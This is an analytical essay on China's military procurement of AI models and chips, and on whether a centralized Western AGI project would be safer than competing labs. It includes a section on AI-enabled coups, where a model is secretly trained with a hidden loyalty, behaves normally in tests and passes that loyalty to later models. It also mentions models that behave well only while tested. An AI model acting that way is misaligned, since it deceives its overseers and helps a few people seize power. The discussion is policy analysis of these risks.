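Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology serve the armed forces. In practice, it looks more like a market with many suppliers than a chain of command. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US* reports that 1,560 organizations won at least one contract, but only 338 won more than one. Close to three-quarters of those 338 were newer kinds of suppliers that reported no state ownership.

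Private ownership doesn't make these companies independent of the state. In an earlier study of 273 AI equipment suppliers, CSET found that most were private technology companies founded after 2010, but many had received money, equipment, staff or information from the state, directly or indirectly.

China's military wants AI for much the same work as the Pentagon does. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of its requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid for a contract, focusing on command, communications, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. It also found tests of AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, for tracking ships, and for finding targets on land, at sea and in space, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The military displayed some of the hardware at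 its parade in September 2025, including autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets.

Language models are a newer part of these requests. McFaul and Bresnick describe several that name DeepSeek:

- In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and other large models and carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
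- In August 2025, another unit wanted a system that would translate, extract information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- One request was for a system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles.
- Another was for use in propaganda and "psychological attack".

The August system resembles the American uses of language models in office work and intelligence analysis. A command system for drones would be a bigger step, but the description doesn't specify whether the model would choose targets or only turn an officer's words into instructions for other software.

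*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study by Cheung and Lau (2025) for the Jamestown Foundation think tank in Washington, found that military experts hoped to use DeepSeek throughout the chain from sensors to commanders. It also found that some powerful institutions inside the military supported its use while others doubted its value.

Some units want American chips to run these models. In May 2025, a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which the United States bars companies from selling to China, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. Sixteen would be enough to run the models but far too few to train a frontier one. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they can't tell how many of the chips the military received. Many other requests require Chinese technology.

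### What a tender can prove

Most of this evidence comes from notices that the military publishes when it wants to buy something. The studies vary in size and method:

| Study | What it counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's supplier study, summarized by Army Recognition | 2,857 contract awards | 2023 and 2024 |
| Probasco and colleagues | Thousands of requests for proposals | 2023 and 2024 |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related procurement documents | The three years to April 2026 |
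| Cheung and Lau | Several hundred tenders | Six months of 2025 |

A procurement request is good evidence that a unit wanted a particular system. If hundreds of units ask for similar systems, the military as a whole probably wants them. An award notice also shows that a company won the contract. Neither document shows that the supplier delivered the system, that it worked or that anyone used it outside a test. Some units may also have named DeepSeek because it was famous in 2025, without having a clear use for it.

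Search terms can inflate counts of military AI tenders. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) counts 1,617 tenders that contain Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence", a search that could include smart lighting for a barracks. But public tenders can understate military use, since the most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear in them.

Reuters found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, but couldn't verify all the tenders that the Jamestown researchers had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

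### Do the labs help the military?

The Cairo Review says there is "no evidence" that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States. But in June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reports that the official also accused the company of sharing user data with China's surveillance apparatus and using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips.

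The tenders can't settle this disagreement, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. A military unit can hire a contractor to download the model, install it on servers inside a closed network and connect it to the unit's databases. DeepSeek doesn't have to help and may never find out. Recorded Future (2025) judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely adapted foreign models as well as Chinese ones to make intelligence tools, which doesn't show that the foreign developers work for the Chinese army.

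The State Department official made a more serious accusation, that the help went beyond open access to the models. If this is true, the Cairo Review's claim is wrong about at least one major lab. But the official was anonymous, and an accusation is much weaker evidence than a contract or a record of payments.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, which already included Tencent. The listing is limited evidence that these companies work directly with the military, because the legal test is broad enough to cover a company that has never sold anything to the armed forces. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* reports that the Pentagon based the designations on the companies' affiliation with China's industry ministry, arguing that they support the defence industry even if they have no direct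 relationship with the armed forces. Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, reports that Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the label.

China's draft export rules would ban companies from sending abroad the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Chinese outlet Global Times. The ban suggests that somebody in China is building these agents or soon will be. It doesn't identify the builders, who might be defence contractors and not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

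There is therefore some public evidence that Chinese labs cooperate with the military, but much more that the military uses Chinese models. The comparison with the United States is also uneven, because cooperation that becomes public there could easily remain secret in China. The Pentagon announces its contracts with frontier labs, and American journalists found out about Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency.

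The labs' intentions may not matter much to a military planner in Washington, because if DeepSeek releases a better model, the PLA can use it whether or not the company approves. McFaul and Bresnick argue from this that chip sales should be restricted, since anything that slows the commercial labs will also slow the military.

### How each side reads the other

According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that Washington won't let a company's values limit the state once AI is strategically important. The article predicts that Beijing will treat the restriction on Fable 5 as further evidence, and lists similar events, such as a former head of the agency joining OpenAI's board. It does not name the analysts, so it is hard to judge how widely Chinese officials share their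 view.

This reading is only partly right. The Pentagon punished Anthropic, but the company kept its limits and later sold shares at a very high valuation. A Chinese company that fought the defence ministry in public would be unlikely to do so well. Analysts used to China's system may underestimate how much an American company can resist its government.

American analysts make a similar mistake when they describe Chinese labs as already effectively nationalized. Beijing has great power over these companies, but being able to block a release does not mean it plans to build weapons. The Pentagon blurs this distinction when it treats Alibaba's link to a civilian ministry as a contribution to the defence industry.

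Each government can cite the other's response as proof that it was right. On 22 June, two weeks after the Pentagon updated its list, China announced export and procurement restrictions on 56 American entities, probably in retaliation, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). The security dilemma also applies to China's own controls. Rules that keep engineers in the country and models under licence look like precautions to the Chinese government but like mobilization to the US government.

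The American rule on overseas compute could make it easier for China to direct its AI labs. Labs that lose access to data centres abroad will need more capacity at home, where the state buys, leases and increasingly coordinates it. Moonshot would then be less free to ignore official advice than when it rented Nvidia chips abroad. The rule may still be worthwhile for Washington if it delays the PLA's access to better models. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and American officials will decide case by case.

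## Would a single government project be safer?

A government project could be likely and still be a mistake. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls such a project inevitable but leaves open whether it will be any good.

A single government project would probably be safer than five unsupervised labs if it were competent and accountable, but probably less safe than five well-supervised labs if it were secret and answered only to the president. Forethought, a small organization that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, argues in its research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. But officials may have to choose the number before anyone knows how well the government would run a project or supervise the labs.

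### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner wants elected governments to control superintelligence, as they control the armed forces in a democracy, because he expects it to be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first. He doesn't want a chief executive or a non-profit board to control it. He thinks a lab's chief executive could even overthrow the government without the employees' help, because AI would by then do most of their work. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

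This is a good argument for letting elected officials decide on military uses, but a weaker one for a single project, because AI may remove one of the restraints that Aschenbrenner relies on. Generals can refuse an illegal order because the government needs them. If a model can replace a lab's employees, it can probably replace many soldiers and civil servants too, and it won't refuse an order unless someone has trained it to. The wartime precedent isn't reassuring either, since most of Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. To avoid repeating that, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the AI project's key officials.

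He thinks the risk of espionage is almost enough on its own to justify the Project. Keeping Chinese intelligence out, in his view, would require researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and work in rooms built for classified material, and the government would have to guard the data centres. The labs' security was weak to begin with. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The third level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but only the highest levels are meant to stop a hostile state.

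The government could, however, protect several labs or make them meet a strict standard. Forethought says that a single project would have fewer systems to defend but would be a more tempting target, and might provoke serious attacks before its defences were ready. A thief who broke into a merged project would also find every lab's secrets in one place. Government secrecy has failed under similar conditions before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and in 2017 hackers published tools stolen from the National Security Agency.

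Aschenbrenner also wants the Project to be able to slow down. A lab that pauses for three months to check a worrying model may fall behind one that doesn't, so competing labs would have to coordinate before any of them could pause without that risk. A single project would have no domestic rival and could "spend some of our lead" on safety.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose, for illustration, that any project that builds superintelligence has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If five labs each build one and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. But labs use similar methods, so a flaw that makes one lose control might well do the same to the others, and then five projects would be little more dangerous than one. Using the same 10% for a merged project also assumes that it would be as careful as each separate lab.

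The case for a single project may be overstated. Labs gain from finding faults in each other's models and from looking more responsible than their competitors, and a merger would end both incentives. Forethought notes that a project Washington had founded to beat China would also be politically hard to stop shortly before it reached its goal, even with a comfortable lead. Even Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would handle such a crisis competently, though he thinks start-ups would do worse. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down a little in 2026 while they were still competing.

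Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that once superintelligence arrives, the Project would use it to protect infrastructure from new kinds of attack, shut down other people's dangerous systems and stop states such as Russia, Iran and North Korea from using superintelligence to build new weapons. He proposes two agreements to make this acceptable. Close allies would join the Project, as Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Other countries would give up their own projects in return for the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them.

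The Quebec Agreement is an awkward model because Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear research with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, whose drafters didn't know about the agreement. A country that gave up its own superintelligence would depend on a similar promise from a far stronger state, and could do little if a later president broke that promise.

The Project might also be too weak to impose order. The plan assumes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that whoever has it can dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build AGI would necessarily get one. If they are right, the United States could take the risks of a race and still have to bargain with a nuclear-armed China.

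### Labs as a check on each other

If a lab misused its models today, its competitors would have the expertise to notice and commercial reasons to publicize it. Competition also pushes labs to sell their best systems cheaply, which gives the rest of the world access to them. A single project could keep its best models to itself without losing customers to a rival. It would probably also be closer to the White House than any of several labs, because the president's attention would be less divided. Forethought considers this concentration of power the main reason to oppose a merger.

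Supporters of a single project can reply that good design would preserve much of what competition provides. The project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell its models. The law could restrict its lobbying and forbid it to invest in media companies. Such rules would help, but only as long as the government was willing to follow them, and a government that had become much more powerful through the project could drop them. A lab with competitors, by contrast, has to sell its models to survive.

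Power could also become concentrated if the labs stay separate, because the first lab to automate its research might leave the others far behind. To limit this, Forethought proposes requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. The rule would keep rivals from falling too far behind, but more organizations would then hold weights that someone could steal.

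Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralization is "probably net bad". This depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is below 10%. Someone who puts that chance at 50% might reasonably accept a greater risk of tyranny in return for a project that could stop development.

### How a few people could seize power

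Coups have usually needed many helpers. Soldiers had to follow the plotters and officials had to keep the country running afterwards, so a plot could fail if enough of them refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally.
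- Someone could train a model to serve them secretly. It would behave normally in tests, spread through the army and government, and perhaps pass the hidden loyalty on to the models it helped to build.
- A few people could keep for themselves models that were far better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, weapons design, strategy or persuasion.

The plotters might be a lab's executives, military officers, or an elected president who wanted to stay in office. A single project would help them by making exclusive access normal, since no other American organization would have comparable models. Fewer outside experts could find a hidden loyalty in the models. The project would also probably belong to the branch of government that commands the armed forces, so a president who wanted personally loyal machines wouldn't have to persuade an independent company to build them.

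Aschenbrenner's best answer is that the executives of private labs could also use AI to seize power, and they are not elected. With five labs, five groups of executives might attempt a coup, and a government that had fallen far behind in AI might be unable to stop them. This is a good reason for the government to keep capable models and experts of its own. But executives who attempted a coup would face the state and four rival labs, while a president who misused the only project would face much weaker opposition.

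Davidson and his colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, letting auditors look for hidden loyalties, and having the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. A government project could adopt the first two measures, and might enforce them more consistently than five companies would, but it could not offer several independent suppliers.

Nobody has tried to seize a major country this way, so the argument rests on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The argument doesn't depend on AI having hostile goals, though such goals would make matters worse. Someone who had replaced an army with machines would have few people left to call on if the machines turned out to be misaligned.

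### Sabotage and the risk of war

China might try to sabotage an American project before knowing whether it would succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an open bid for AI dominance threatens other states because the country making it could either lose control of its AI, endangering everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Those rivals would therefore have a motive to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or, in the extreme case, by bombing a data centre. If every government expects such sabotage, none will dare to bid for dominance.

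Hendrycks and his co-authors, Eric Schmidt (Google's former chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta), call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside them, and tell each other in advance how they would escalate.

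The fear behind this idea has precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so Iran's experience is a better guide to what sabotage can achieve. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but the country later installed more.

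Deterrence through sabotage also requires a government to know how close its rival is to success, a problem that nuclear deterrence mostly avoids. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack if enough of its missiles survive, but sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds. Missile launches are visible from space, while the start of an intelligence explosion might look like normal operation at a data centre. A government that was unsure might attack too early or wait too long.

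Another difficulty, identified in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), is that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival states to watch the project and interfere with it. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan, because if the Project kept Chinese spies out, Beijing would lose the information it needed to judge whether an attack was necessary, and might assume the worst.

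Defenders of the Project can fairly say that separate labs face the same danger, because China already sees American companies working with American spies, and that a government could defend its data centres better than a company can. A merger would still be provocative, because it would confirm an intention that outsiders can now only suspect, and might put many of the most valuable chips and researchers in one place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, defining a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They think such a war is more likely if neither side can credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the other.

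### What secrecy does to safety

A classified project would have fewer people to notice its mistakes and fewer ways for them to object. In December 1949, operators at the Hanford plutonium plant released radioactive iodine over eastern Washington state in a secret experiment. Residents didn't find out until 1986. By contrast, the Hugging Face breach became public in the month it happened, and its victim was an independent company that could speak freely.

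Secret projects can be safe. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors under strict classification since the 1950s, with no publicly known reactor accident. Companies hide embarrassing failures too, and staff in a secure project might discuss dangerous capabilities more frankly without competitors and journalists listening. But the Navy's engineers understood how to build a safe reactor, whereas nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. A secret AI project would therefore have much more to lose by excluding academics, rival researchers and other critics who might see what its own staff had missed.

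### How one institute rates the options

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants the world to be able to stop dangerous AI development. They compare a US national project with three other scenarios. In "light-touch", private labs continue with little government interference. In "threat of sabotage", fear of attack keeps every country's progress slow, much as in MAIM. In "off switch and halt", governments build the means to stop frontier AI, then agree to use them. "Lock-in" means a harmful state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

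| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In these ratings, a national project is safer than light regulation only on misuse, because dangerous models would spread less. The risk of losing control is equally high under both, and the risks of war and lock-in are higher under a national project.

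The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they attach no probabilities to them. Both believe that humanity will lose control by default if anyone builds superintelligence soon, so they were bound to favor a halt over a plan to build it quickly. Someone more optimistic about alignment could change the first column and still accept their ratings for war and lock-in.

The table also leaves out an important option between light-touch and a national project, which is to make private labs pass strict government tests before they train or release a model.

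### Safeguards for a merged project

If a national project is coming anyway, its design matters more than the debate over whether to have one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes how to make such a project less dangerous, without arguing for or against it.

Many of its proposals are meant to get bad news to senior leaders. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their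 case.

The labs' own rules give an idea of how often the compute trigger would lead to new tests. In 2025 OpenAI's framework called for them at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, a project would be due for new tests about every three, six or eight months, respectively. An intelligence explosion would make tests due far more often, and human testers might not keep up.

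Under other proposals, technical staff as well as managers could trigger an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to present evidence that it was safe to proceed, and a board of technical experts could stop it from training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks wouldn't judge their own work. Specialists would prepare for crises such as theft of model weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

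The board is the most important of these safeguards and probably the most fragile. Congress would have to give it legal authority over a project the president regarded as vital to national defence. The Supreme Court has recently strengthened the president's power to dismiss the heads of executive agencies, so he might be able to replace board members who said no. Even a board protected from dismissal would have trouble ordering a long pause if intelligence agencies reported that China was about to take the lead.

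For that reason, the project would also fund technology for verifying an international agreement, and would plan from the start for the possibility that it couldn't build AGI safely. This is a sensible precaution, though officials who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars trying to win the race might be reluctant to announce that nobody should build AGI.

### Does China have to agree?

People who favour a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with scores. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

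They object that racing is much more dangerous for the racer than these scores imply, and that one country's choice influences the other's. The first objection is enough to change the game. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra danger reduces the score for racing alone from 4 to 2, and the score when both race from 2 to 1. Holding back is then the better choice if the rival also holds back. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, a country can expect 3*p* points from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half.

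In this version, beliefs about China matter more than ambition. The evidence that Beijing has no crash programme makes restraint more reasonable, but an open American project could reduce *p* by giving Beijing a reason to start one. The three main alternatives to a national project require very different amounts of cooperation from China.

### Mandatory testing of private labs

Testing requires the least cooperation from China, because Washington can impose it alone. Belfield describes how it could grow out of existing reporting requirements. Labs would first have to submit a risk assessment before a large training run, then meet stricter security standards, then let auditors check how data centres use their chips, and finally get permission to release a model. Only labs that complied could accumulate the chips needed for a frontier model. Training compute would determine which labs the rules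 covered, because regulators can measure it in advance but often can't tell what a model can do until it has been trained.

Whether such a system could stop a release depends on its details. OpenAI's June 2026 framework would make testing before release mandatory, but the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a lab could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, also from June, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two of the dangers that OpenAI wants the tests to cover. If Congress cancelled state laws before federal testers had working methods, it would remove rules that already apply without an effective replacement.

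Mandatory testing could fail if the agency had too few staff or relied on the labs to design their own tests, or if a model behaved well only while being tested. It would also fail politically if Congress came to believe that every delay helped China. Testing wouldn't require an agreement with China, but the American lead would have to be long enough for Washington to tolerate the delays. Testing American labs would also do nothing about a dangerous Chinese model whose weights anyone could download.

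To deal with foreign models, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear plants. A companion agreement would allow only countries with certified rules to import advanced chips. China would have to accept inspectors in return for chips. That deal was more attractive when he proposed it in 2024 than it is now, because Beijing is steering its companies towards Chinese chips.

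### An allied public-private partnership

Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and the companies carry out the largest training runs together at well-guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that this could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one state or one company, because no single government would control it.

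Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) discusses Intelsat, a consortium that Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, as one possible model for an international project that treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. The United States had well over half the votes at first, so it could join without giving up control. A similar arrangement for AGI would make a partnership easier to create, but it would also leave the other members with little power to stop an American president who abused the partnership.

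The partnership could start without China's consent, but it would need China not to treat it as a hostile alliance, which is a lot to expect if its members also controlled the supply of chips. Beijing might find a Western coalition more threatening than an American project, since it would have more money and include more of the chip industry. The partnership might also fail before China reacts, because allies would hesitate to pool their best researchers with a government that changes its export rules at short notice. Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation" would be another obstacle. If the partnership absorbed every Western lab, it would also lose much of the competition that Forethought considers a safeguard, though several governments would be watching.

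### An agreed halt

A halt would require the most from China. Barnett and Scher want governments to first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop frontier AI on demand. Governments would then use it to suspend development everywhere until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades.

Both countries would have to declare their large data centres, let outsiders check what the chips were doing and accept the same limits. Verification may be easier than it sounds because the chip industry is concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods that governments control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. This advantage will shrink as China builds its own supply chain.

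Better algorithms would make a halt harder to maintain. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 after five years, less than 0.5% as much. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters of chips, or governments would have to restrict some kinds of research as well as large training runs. A halt could also fail if one side hid a data centre, if the two governments disagreed about when it was safe to resume, or if voters grew tired of waiting for new medicines and other benefits.

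Neither government has agreed to anything close to this. The off switch is a more realistic first step, because a government can prepare to stop AI development without believing that it should stop now. But each side would still have to show the other where its most important chips are, and if the agreement broke down, either side could use that information to choose targets.
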